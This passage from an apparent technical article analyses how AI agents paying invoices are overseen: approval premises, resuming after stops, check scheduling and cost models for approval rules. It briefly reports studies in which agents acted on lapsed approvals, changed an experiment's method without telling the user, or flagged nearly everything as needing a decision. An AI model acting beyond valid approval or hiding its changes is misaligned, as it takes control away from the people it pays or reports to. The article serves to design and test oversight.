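Most of the losses are small, but AuthGraph lost 13 percentage points with the weaker model on AgentDyn, where agents have to change their plans during the run.

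Two further tests suggest that refusing every unplanned step would reduce task completion much more. In An and colleagues' test, IPIGuard completed 69.1% of harmless tasks when it could add read-only calls and 51.6% when it couldn't. On another benchmark, removing ToolFence's option to approve proposals cut task completion under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was lower than with no defence. Attack success fell only from 5.1% to 4.8%. A system can therefore be strict about payments and messages while allowing extra look-ups and reviewed proposals.

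### Which part of the plan still applies

Robotics researchers faced this problem in the early 1970s with Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that carried out plans such as pushing a box into another room. A push could fail, or the box could turn out to be somewhere else. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wanted the robot to reuse as much of its plan as possible when this happened.

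They stored each plan in a *triangle table*, which recorded the facts that each step needed and whether an earlier step or the starting situation supplied them. From this table, software could work out the *kernel* for any step, which is the set of facts that had to be true for the robot to resume there and still reach its goal. The kernel for step i contains everything that step i and the later steps need, except facts that those steps will produce in time themselves.

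The software looked for the latest step whose kernel was true and continued from there. If the box was already in the right room, the robot could skip the push, and if the push had failed, it could try again. If no kernel was true, the robot needed a new plan.

The same method works on the invoice run. Suppose the approved summary states that all three suppliers have been paid. These are the kernels for the last three steps:

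| Resume from | What must be true |
| --- | --- |
| Pay Birch | Alder is paid. Birch and Cedar are unpaid, and both suppliers' accounts match |
| Pay Cedar | Alder and Birch are paid. Cedar is unpaid, and its accounts match |
| Send the summary | Alder, Birch and Cedar are paid |

After the stop, Alder is paid, Birch is unpaid and Birch's accounts don't match, so none of these kernels is true. Nothing is wrong with Cedar's invoice, but the run can't resume even at Cedar's payment because the summary requires Birch to be paid. If the summary listed which payments went through and which the agent held back, the agent could pay Cedar and finish.

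A robot can usually push a box again without harm, but an agent that repeats a payment sends the money twice, so "unpaid" has to be one of the conditions.

### What to do after a stop

Alder now has its 1,180 euros, and Birch's 940 are on hold. There are four main options for the rest of the run:

| Option | In the invoice run | When it makes sense |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold everything | Cedar and the summary wait | The cause might affect the other steps too |
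| Continue independent steps | The agent pays Cedar | The other steps don't rely on what failed |
| Undo earlier steps | The agent asks Alder to return the money | The task is useful only if every step succeeds |
| Ask for approval of the remaining plan | The user sees the two payments still to make and the new summary | The remaining steps have changed, or the user has to make a choice |

Cedar's payment can continue while Birch is on hold only if it doesn't need anything from Birch and the total stays within any limit it shares with other payments. It needs Cedar's invoice and register entry, neither of which comes from Birch. Paying Cedar would bring the total to 3,490 euros, within the 4,500 limit used earlier.

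Whether the other payments can go ahead also depends on why the agent stopped. If Birch's invoice is simply wrong, Cedar's payment can go ahead. But if the register had returned a different account for every supplier, the register might be faulty, and the agent should hold everything. The agent should also wait if there were signs that someone had tampered with the mailbox, because the attacker could have changed the amount even though Cedar's account matches.

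The designer should also compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a mistake. If Cedar's invoice is due next week, an hour's delay does almost no harm. If the invoice is due today and carries a late fee, continuing makes more sense.

In this run, the agent could reasonably pay Cedar if the user agreed in advance that one failed payment shouldn't hold up the others. It can also send the summary if the user has approved wording that covers held payments, such as "Paid 2 invoices, total 3,490 euros. Held back: Birch." Otherwise the summary should wait, because an email saying that all three suppliers had been paid would be false, and the user wouldn't have approved a version the agent rewrote.

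### Undoing completed steps

Databases can undo a partly finished task using *sagas*, a method Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987 for long transactions made up of smaller ones. Each step has a *compensating action* that counteracts it. If the fourth step fails, the software runs the compensating actions for the third, second and first steps, in that order.

Compensating for an action doesn't fully undo it. If the agent asks Alder to return 1,180 euros, Alder may take a week or refuse, and both companies will still have a record of the payment. An email is even harder to undo, because the finance lead will remember the first message even after a correction. Yang and colleagues therefore mark each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, their interface shows which steps it would restore and which effects it can't compensate for automatically.

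In a study with 37 people, participants felt more in control of recovery with this interface than with a chat interface. Both interfaces showed the same recorded runs, so the result reflects how people felt, not how much damage they could undo.

The agent has no reason to reverse Alder's payment, because the company owed the money whether or not Birch gets paid. If the agent had instead booked a flight and then found that the conference hotel was full, the flight might be useless on its own. Cancelling it could incur a fee, however, so the compensating action is itself a consequential step that the user should approve, either with the original plan or when the need arises.

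### Approving the remaining plan

When the user needs to make a decision, the agent should show them a new plan that starts from the current situation. For the invoice run, the plan would list Alder's payment as complete, Cedar's as ready with its exact amount and account, and Birch's as on hold with both accounts side by side. The user could then enter a confirmed account for Birch or remove Birch from the run.

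The new approval should replace the unused part of the old one. Otherwise, the agent might pay Cedar once under each approval.

The user shouldn't have to approve everything again, though. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes one way to find what a change affects. Software stores the user's instructions, the evidence and the conclusions drawn from them as nodes in a graph. Each node has a version number and records the versions of the nodes it relies on. To check an action, the software looks only at the nodes that the action depends on, directly or indirectly. If the user corrects Birch's account, the change affects Birch's payment and the summary but not Cedar's payment.

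### When an earlier approval no longer holds

A run can also match the plan exactly and still lack approval if a fact behind the approval has changed. For example, if a colleague has already paid Cedar by hand, the agent's call still matches the plan, but the user approved it assuming Cedar was unpaid.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls such facts the *premises* of an approval. He examined 17 advisories about security problems, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after a relevant change, such as someone rewriting an approved script.

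His proposed rule applies at the moment an action takes effect, since a check even a minute earlier can miss a change. At that moment, there must be at least one complete justification, which has five parts:

- **Approval:** it is still in force and covers this exact action.
- **Premises:** the facts it relies on are still true.
- **Earlier steps:** anything that had to finish first has finished.
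- **Match:** the call has the approved operation, target and content.
- **Path:** nobody has cancelled this branch of the run.

The five parts must belong to the same justification. Suppose the user approves a payment to Cedar based on the original invoice, then approves it again based on a corrected invoice for the same amount. Some of the goods arrive damaged, so the user withdraws the second approval but forgets to withdraw the first. Software that checks each part separately will find an approval in force (the first) and a current invoice (the second), and will pay even though no remaining approval covers the current invoice.

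In symbols, if 𝒞 is the set of available justifications, the action may proceed only if

∃J ∈ 𝒞 such that every part of J is valid

A lapsed approval doesn't block the action if another complete justification exists. For instance, the head of finance might have separately approved the corrected invoice.

Different systems may handle the approval and the payment. The approval system can then issue a short-lived, single-use reservation for that exact payment. The payment system uses up the reservation in the same operation that sends the money, so nothing can change between the two steps.

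Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents would notice on their own when an approval had lapsed. He gave five models 18 tasks and included the authorisation rule in the prompt. Given timely notice of the change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and the Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Without notice, all five mostly completed the tasks without valid approval, even when they could have discovered the change with a tool.

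He also ran coding tasks in which someone withdrew permission to publish before the agent published. The service accepted all 12 publications by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models when it checked only that the code was unchanged, and none when it also checked the approval. After the refusal, the agents published to a separate test site in 11 of 12 runs where they had no warning. The instructions included this site as an approved alternative, so the refusal didn't end the work.

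This protection covers only the listed premises. For each payment in the invoice run, the approval screen could show them in one line: "This approval assumes that the invoice is unpaid, has not been withdrawn and matches the register." Stopping at Birch doesn't make any of these premises false for Cedar, so Cedar's approval still holds.

### Raising choices early and reporting changes afterwards

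The agent would avoid many stops if it noticed before the run that the plan was missing something, such as a rule for accounts that differ.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, added three reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent:

1. **Before the work:** after reading a plan that it intends to carry out, the agent looks for important choices that the plan leaves open. It asks the user about them before starting any work that depends on the answer.
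2. **Before reporting, if something changed:** the agent compares what it did with the plan. It then corrects the change, tells the user about it or asks for approval.
3. **Before reporting results:** the agent checks whether the evidence supports its conclusions.

In the last two reviews, the agent has to inspect the relevant code and records rather than rely only on its own summary or on the fact that a command succeeded.

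Sun and colleagues tried this on five research tasks based on publicly documented problems. In one, the agent had to choose the best setting for a classifier, but the plan didn't state whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases that the classifier finds) mattered more. Without the reviews, Codex chose the setting that raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, although recall fell from 1.00 to 0.33. With the reviews, it asked the user first, and the user chose accuracy, so the result was the same.

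In another task, Codex switched to a different way of running an experiment after a failure, which also changed how it generated random numbers. With the reviews, it told the user about the change and restored the original method. Codex disclosed the main problem in all five tasks with the reviews and in none without them. These results are promising, but the researchers ran each task only once under each condition and had chosen tasks with a known problem.

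They also measured false alarms in a separate test, using 50 coding conversations that contained a decision worth raising with the user and 50 that did not. The models received the evidence organised by the researchers' method:

| Model | Important decisions flagged | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna found almost every important decision, but mainly because it flagged almost everything. A user who got that many unnecessary questions would probably stop reading them. GLM-5.3 raised far fewer false alarms but missed nearly half of the important decisions.

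For the invoice run, the first review would be the most useful, because the agent could ask what to do about differing accounts before it paid anyone. At the later reviews, the agent could tell the user that Birch's payment was on hold. Those reviews would come too late to stop a payment to the wrong account, so the check before each payment is still needed.

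## Choosing a rule for each dependent step

For each dependent step in the invoice plan, a designer can rely on the original approval, ask the user again, apply limits or stop the run. Using every safeguard at every step would bring back the repeated questions that plan approval avoids, so the designer has to choose. It helps to decide first where in the run a person should look, and then what should happen there.

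### Where to pause

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In most tasks, people checked only the finished result, and seven of the eight disliked working that way. When something had gone wrong, they usually went through four stages:

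1. **Confirm:** compare the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnose:** go back to the beginning and look for the first mistake.
3. **Correct:** tell the agent what to do instead.
4. **Redo:** wait while the agent repeats that step and everything after it.

Each extra check takes time, but a late check makes diagnosis and redoing slower. Zhou and colleagues' model looks for the schedule with the lowest expected time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. Let c be the time to confirm a result, d the time to inspect one step during diagnosis and r the time to redo one step. Let pₘ be the chance that the agent gets step m right if the earlier steps were right. The expected time is then

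T(i, j) = c + pᵢ₊₁ ⋯ pⱼ · V(j) + Σ qₘ · [(m − i)d + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. V(j) is the lowest expected time from step j to the end, and qₘ is the chance that the first mistake happens at step m.

The user always spends c on the check. If everything is right, the run continues from step j. If step m is the first mistake, the user inspects m − i steps, the agent redoes j − m + 1 steps, and the schedule resumes from the last correct step, m − 1. The formula leaves out the time to write corrections, because each mistake needs one wherever the checks are placed. The original model also lets c, d and r vary by step.

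### Working backwards through five steps

A check always follows the last step, so the calculation works backwards from there. In Zhou and colleagues' five-step example, the chances of success are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time.

If the user has already confirmed the first four steps, only the final check remains:

V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V(4)), so V(4) ≈ 1.53

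V(4) is on both sides because the agent may get step 5 wrong, and the user then has to check it again. If the user has confirmed only three steps, there are two options. Checking after step 4 and again after step 5 would take 3.06 units, while waiting until step 5 would take 2.39, so it is better to wait. The same comparison for each earlier step gives this schedule:

| Last confirmed step | Best next check | Expected time to the end |
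| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | After step 5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | After step 5 | 2.4 |
| 2 | After step 5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | After step 3 | 5.5 |
| None | After step 2 | 7.5 |

The user therefore checks after steps 2 and 5. The row for step 1 matters only if the check after step 2 shows that step 1 was right and step 2 was wrong. By the same formula, checking after every step would take 9.0 units, and checking only at the end would take 9.7. The early check helps because the first two steps are the least reliable, and a mistake there spoils every later step.

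In simulations of a 16-step task, the best schedule had more checks around a group of unreliable steps and fewer where confirming took longer. It had a check after nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70% of the time, but only one check, at the end, when the agent got each step right 99% of the time.

### What happened when people used the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game Overcooked. Each person did each kind of task both with the model's checks and with a single check at the end. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks and 265 seconds with the single check, a saving of 13.54%. Of the participants, 39 (81%) said they preferred the intermediate checks.

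Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the agent made a mistake early and by about 2% when it made one in the middle, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late. Each check was also 38% quicker than a check of the whole task, because people had fewer steps to consider.

The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, but only about two-thirds of runs would contain one at the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues used to schedule the checks. A more accurate agent would make even fewer mistakes, so the extra checks would save less. The experiment also didn't compare the schedule with simpler ones, such as a check halfway through.

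### Steps that the agent can't redo

The model counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. That assumption works for editing an image but not for paying an invoice. If an agent is very accurate, the fastest schedule has one check at the end, after the invoice agent has sent the money and the email. Setting a longer redo time for payments wouldn't solve this, because the agent can't get money back from a thief however long it spends trying.

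Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They suggest adding factors such as financial cost and risk to the model, and requiring a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. They also assume in their model that users recognise a wrong result when they see one, but participants in their first study failed to identify an existing mistake in 5 of 40 trials.

The model is still useful for the steps before anything irreversible. Steps 1 to 3 of the invoice plan are quick to redo, so a single check just before step 4 can catch mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The model can't be used to decide whether the agent should ask about each payment, follow limits or stop.

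### Four rules for one payment

A simple constructed model can compare the rules for an irreversible step. It considers one payment, with invented figures except for m, which comes from Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b | Chance that the value is bad | 0.02 |
| L | Loss if the agent uses a bad value | 2,000 euros |
| k | Cost of asking a person | 2 euros |
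| m | Share of bad values that the person approves | 0.325 |
| e | Share of bad values that fall inside the limits | 0.2 |
| f | Share of good values that fall outside the limits | 0.1 |
| W | Cost of a stop | 15 euros |

With a question, the person can approve the payment straight from the screen, but after a stop, nobody can approve it until someone has checked the value elsewhere, for example by phoning the supplier. That check adds work and delays the payment.

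The chance that a value falls outside the limits is

P = (1 − b)f + b(1 − e) = 0.098 + 0.016 = 0.114

The expected cost of each rule is then:

| Rule | Expected cost | Euros per payment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan approval alone | bL | 40.0 |
| Always ask | k + bmL | 15.0 |
| Limits, with a question outside them | kP + beL + b(1 − e)mL | 18.6 |
| Limits, with a stop outside them | WP + beL | 9.7 |

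With plan approval alone, every bad value causes a loss. Always asking costs 2 euros per payment and prevents about two-thirds of the losses. Under either rule with limits, bad values inside the limits go through, at an expected cost of 8 euros. If the agent asks about values outside the limits, the person approves some of the bad ones, which costs another 10.4 euros. If the agent stops instead, this second loss is avoided.

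It may be surprising that limits with a question cost more than always asking. Asking is so cheap in this example that leaving out most of the questions saves less than 2 euros. But the person would have caught some of the bad values inside the limits, and those now go through without anyone seeing them. Limits with a question are cheaper only if

be(1 − m)L < k(1 − P)

The left side is the extra loss from the questions the agent no longer asks, and the right side is the saving. With these figures, the condition holds only when e is below about 0.065. The limits would have to exclude more than 93% of bad values, and a ceiling on the amount alone is unlikely to do that.

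### How much the ranking depends on the figures

Limits with a stop are the cheapest of the four rules here, but other figures would change the result. Each row of this table changes one figure and keeps the rest:

| Change | Cheapest of the four rules |
| --- | --- |
| The possible loss is below about 21 euros | Plan approval alone |
| The possible loss is between about 21 and 285 euros | Limits, with a question outside them |
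| The person approves fewer than 19% of bad values | Always ask |
| More than a third of bad values fall inside the limits | Always ask |
| A stop costs more than about 61 euros | Always ask |

Limits with a question work best for moderate losses, when stops cost more than the extra bad payments they would prevent. For a loss of 2,000 euros, better limits alone wouldn't make this rule the cheapest. Even if only 5% of bad values fell inside the limits, a stop would have to cost more than about 108 euros for that to happen.

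The 9.7 euro figure also holds only if whoever investigates a stop never approves a bad value. If they approved one bad value in ten, the cost would rise to 12.9 euros. A stop is therefore worth much less if people get used to approving values without checking them.

The model also assumes, for simplicity, that every bad value causes the same loss. In practice, limits restrict the size of a loss too, so a wrong payment that passes a ceiling of 2,500 euros does less damage than the 11,800 euros that Alder's extra zero could have cost. Leaving this out makes both rules with limits look somewhat worse than they are.

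A fifth rule is cheaper than all four. Software stops any payment outside the limits, and a person reviews the payments inside them. The expected cost is

WP + k(1 − P) + bemL ≈ 6.1 euros

The limits block bad values that the user might approve by mistake, and the user may catch bad values inside the limits. Asking the user as well as applying the limits costs about 1.8 euros more per payment, which is worthwhile if the user catches at least 22% of the bad values inside the limits. The extra cost could be lower if the agent reads the invoices before asking the user to approve the plan, because the user then sees those payments anyway.

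### How reliable the reviewer is

The value of m matters a great deal and is the hardest to estimate. The 32.5% figure comes from the chronological log that Hossain and colleagues tested, in a study where half of the requests were malicious. Only one payment in fifty is bad here, so the real figure could be higher. If it were 55%, as with the study's shortest prompt, always asking would cost 24 euros.

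The model also leaves out payments that a person wrongly refuses. Participants using the log refused 15 of 120 legitimate actions. If people refused good payments at the same rate and each refusal cost as much as a stop, always asking would cost 16.8 euros instead of 15.

Using the same m for every rule probably isn't fair either. Only 2% of the questions concern a bad value when the agent asks about every payment, compared with 14% when it asks only about values outside the limits, and the person answers far fewer questions in the second case. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as questions accumulate, so the best threshold for asking depends on how many questions it produces. In the payment example, asking only about values outside the limits would beat always asking if people approved fewer than about 21% of the bad values they saw outside the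 limits, while still approving 32.5% when asked about every payment.

Other published models handle the reviewer differently. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), an agent should ask when the cost of asking is less than the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost. In the payment example, that means k < bL, or 2 < 40. This treats the answer as always correct. Allowing for the reviewer's mistakes gives

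k < b(1 − m)L, or 2 < 27

so asking is still much better than relying on plan approval alone. *Act or Escalate?* also includes a proof that costs rise when an agent misjudges its own accuracy. An overconfident agent asks too rarely, so the company should estimate b from the results of earlier runs and not from the agent's stated confidence.

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) allows for mistakes by the helper, a stronger model that takes over the task. If that model succeeded 95% of the time, an agent with a 98% chance of success would do better to continue alone. But an approver doesn't redo the work, so they can be useful with a much worse record. Someone who misses a third of the bad payments still catches the other two-thirds, which is useful provided they don't refuse too many good ones.

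*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers what share of an agent's actions should run without review. In its formula, the expected harm per action grows with that share, because one unreviewed mistake can lead to others. It is best to review about a fifth of actions when the harm from an action is about a third of the cost of reviewing it, and all of them when the harm exceeds that cost. The expected harm from a payment here is 40 euros and a review costs 2, so every payment would need one. But the formula counts only the reviewer's time as the cost of a reviewed action, which assumes that reviewers never approve a bad one. Nobody has fitted the model to data, either.

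### Whether a model could review the step

If people miss a third of bad values, a designer might have another model check each payment. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested this with agents that handled refunds, cancellations and stock corrections for a simulated online shop. Before each irreversible action, a supervising model saw the run so far and the proposed action, but didn't know whether the run would succeed. It could replace only one action per run.

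Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success. Each of the five supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the failing runs and in one to eight of the successful ones. But their interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. The supervisors were better at noticing problems than at choosing actions that fixed them, which is an argument for letting a model hold a payment but not correct it.

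GPT-6.1 Sol scored lowest as a supervisor but was among the better models at explaining the same failures afterwards. It improved the success rate by 45 points when it saw the whole failed run, but by only 31 when it acted during the run. It often told the agent early on to read another document, but the agent could still make the same mistake later. A model that writes convincing reports about past failures may therefore be a poor choice for approving payments during a run.

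These results don't give a value for m. A supervisor could step in before any irreversible action in a run, so a supervisor that stepped in during a failing run didn't necessarily spot the bad action. The agents' mistakes were also honest, and nobody was trying to deceive the supervisor.

### Four questions to ask in order

The comparison suggests four questions for each dependent step:

1. **Can the step be undone?** If the agent can undo or repeat it cheaply, plan approval is enough, and Zhou and colleagues' model can help to place any checks. Reading a file in the company's own system usually qualifies. Payments and emails don't.
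2. **Can someone write good limits?** Good limits exclude most bad values and few good ones. An exact match with a reliable record is usually better than a ceiling, because a thief can ask for an ordinary amount. If good limits exist, software should enforce them.
3. **Can a reviewer tell a bad value from a good one?** If the screen gives the person something to compare the value with, the agent should ask about whatever the limits don't settle. Otherwise a question adds work but little protection. Someone has to obtain better evidence first, or the step should stay with a person.
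4. **What does a stop cost?** If waiting is cheap, software should hold any value outside the limits until someone has investigated it. If waiting is expensive, the agent should ask a person who can answer immediately and has the evidence to hand.

The order of the questions matters because an early answer can make later ones unnecessary. If the agent can repeat a register look-up, for example, nobody needs to estimate how well people review it. If nobody can write good limits, the system has to rely on the reviewer, so the designer should put most of their effort into the approval screen.

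When the possible loss is small, skipping the last three questions is reasonable even if the step is irreversible. With the figures above, plan approval alone is the cheapest rule when the possible loss is below about 21 euros.

### The rule for each step of the invoice plan

The payment step contains several open values, and they don't all need the same rule:

| Step or value | Can it be undone? | Good limits | Can a reviewer tell? | Cost of a stop | Rule |
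| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Find the invoices | Nothing to undo | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Plan approval |
| 2. Read each invoice | Nothing to undo | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Plan approval |
| 3. Look up the accounts | Nothing to undo | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Plan approval |
| 4. Amount of each payment | No | A ceiling based on past invoices | Usually, with the invoice and past payments on screen | Low, unless payment is due today | Stop above the ceiling and show the other amounts to the user |
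| 4. Account | No | Exact match with the register | Not from the screen alone | Low, unless payment is due today | Stop if the accounts differ |
| 4. Number of payments | No | One per supplier | Yes, from the payment records | Low | Stop at a second payment |
| 5. Text of the summary | No | Fixed wording with blanks | Yes | Very low | Plan approval of the wording |

The amount and the account show why the third question matters. A user who sees 11,800 euros next to a list of payments of about 1,200 will probably notice the extra zero. But a user who sees two account numbers for Birch can't tell which is right. Asking them to choose would encourage a guess, so the agent should stop, which makes someone phone Birch.

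If the company lets the agent read its mail and the register first, the run could go like this:

1. The agent carries out steps 1 to 3, and software applies the limits, including a ceiling of 2,500 euros per payment.
2. Software holds Birch's 940 euros because the accounts differ.
3. The user sees the payments of 1,180 euros to Alder and 2,310 euros to Cedar, their total of 3,490 euros and the wording of the summary, and approves them together.
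4. Software checks again that nobody has paid either invoice, and the agent pays both.
5. The finance lead receives the summary: "Paid 2 invoices, total 3,490 euros. Held back: Birch."
6. Someone phones Birch using a number from an earlier contract. If Birch confirms an account, the user approves that exact payment separately.

This takes one decision, or two if Birch confirms its account. If the agent may not read anything before approval, the user can approve the original five steps with the same limits. The agent would still pay Alder and Cedar and hold Birch's payment, but nobody would see the two amounts beforehand. In the cost model, the difference is between 6.1 and 9.7 euros per payment, which the company might accept.

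The table would look different in another company. If late payments to Birch stopped a production line, each stop could cost thousands of euros, and someone would need to be available to answer during the run. If the register were often out of date, requiring an exact match would hold up many good payments, and the company should fix the register before relying on it.

### How this compares with published guidance

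Many guides recommend asking before every irreversible action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, says an agent should ask for confirmation if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so even a small payment within the limits always needs confirmation, because it is irreversible.

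That is a sensible default when nobody has estimated the costs. In the payment example, it is much better than plan approval alone, at 15 euros compared with 40. But it relies entirely on the reviewer at the steps where a mistake does the most harm. Adding a firm limit would protect the company when the reviewer isn't paying attention.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gives more detailed advice. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval in four kinds of case:

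- **High stakes:** for example, changing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare.
- **Irreversible actions:** such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments.
- **Unusual behaviour:** for example, the agent opens a database that its work doesn't involve.
- **Limits set by the user:** such as approval for purchases above a certain amount.

Steps 4 and 5 of the invoice plan both count as irreversible on this list. IMDA also describes lighter oversight, in which an agent needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. A payment threshold alone would be a poor rule for the invoice run. Birch's payment of 940 euros is the smallest of the three, so any threshold low enough to apply to it would also apply to Alder's and Cedar's.

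IMDA's case studies include approaches closer to the one suggested here. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scores each type of IT request by how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could reverse it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. People alone handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Dayos's scheme covers the first and third of the four questions, but not limits on individual values or the drawbacks of stopping.

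Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses limits with a stop for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources sets a ceiling for the total bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The same authorisation limits which employee records the agent may use and how much it may accept in expense claims. Special hardware blocks any action outside these limits before it happens and records it. This rule suits payroll because the company already knows roughly what it will pay.

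IMDA also recommends refusing an action by default if the approval system fails or the approver can't be reached. In the invoice run, a payment should therefore wait if the user doesn't answer, even if they have approved similar payments before. Asking then has some of the same drawbacks as stopping, which matters more if a company's approvers are often away.

IMDA advises that approval screens show short, clear requests instead of long logs, with useful context such as the risk. Hossain and colleagues' results support the advice on context more than the advice on length, so a shorter screen should omit routine detail but keep the exact values and their sources.

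### Testing the rules with real people

The choice between rules still rests partly on assumptions, because no study discussed here compares all four for the same payment. Yan's study comes closest, comparing approval of each action, review by a model and user-written rules. Among randomly assigned participants, user-written rules blocked 19 percentage points less overreach than model review (95% interval 4.4 to 33.5 points). But the study didn't test a numerical ceiling or an exact match with a register.

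A company can measure the missing figures itself. Its past invoices would show how many good payments the proposed limits would have stopped, which gives f. Known frauds and errors would give a rough value for e, although few companies have enough of them for a precise estimate. Records of earlier stops would show how long people took to resolve them.

Finding m is harder. IMDA recommends monitoring how often people reject or change an agent's actions, since a low rate may mean that they approve everything automatically. But if only one payment in fifty is bad, even a perfect reviewer would reject only 2%, so a low rate is weak evidence of automatic approval. IMDA also suggests tracking how quickly people respond. This could identify someone who approves payments without reading them, but not someone who reads carefully and still misses the problem.

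*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring whether people detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take and whether the system recovers. A company could measure detection by occasionally adding a false invoice to a test run, with the payment tool disconnected, and recording whether the approver notices. If approvers caught more than about four in five false invoices, always asking could be cheaper than limits with a stop. If they caught fewer than about one in five, even the extra question inside the limits would not be worth its cost.
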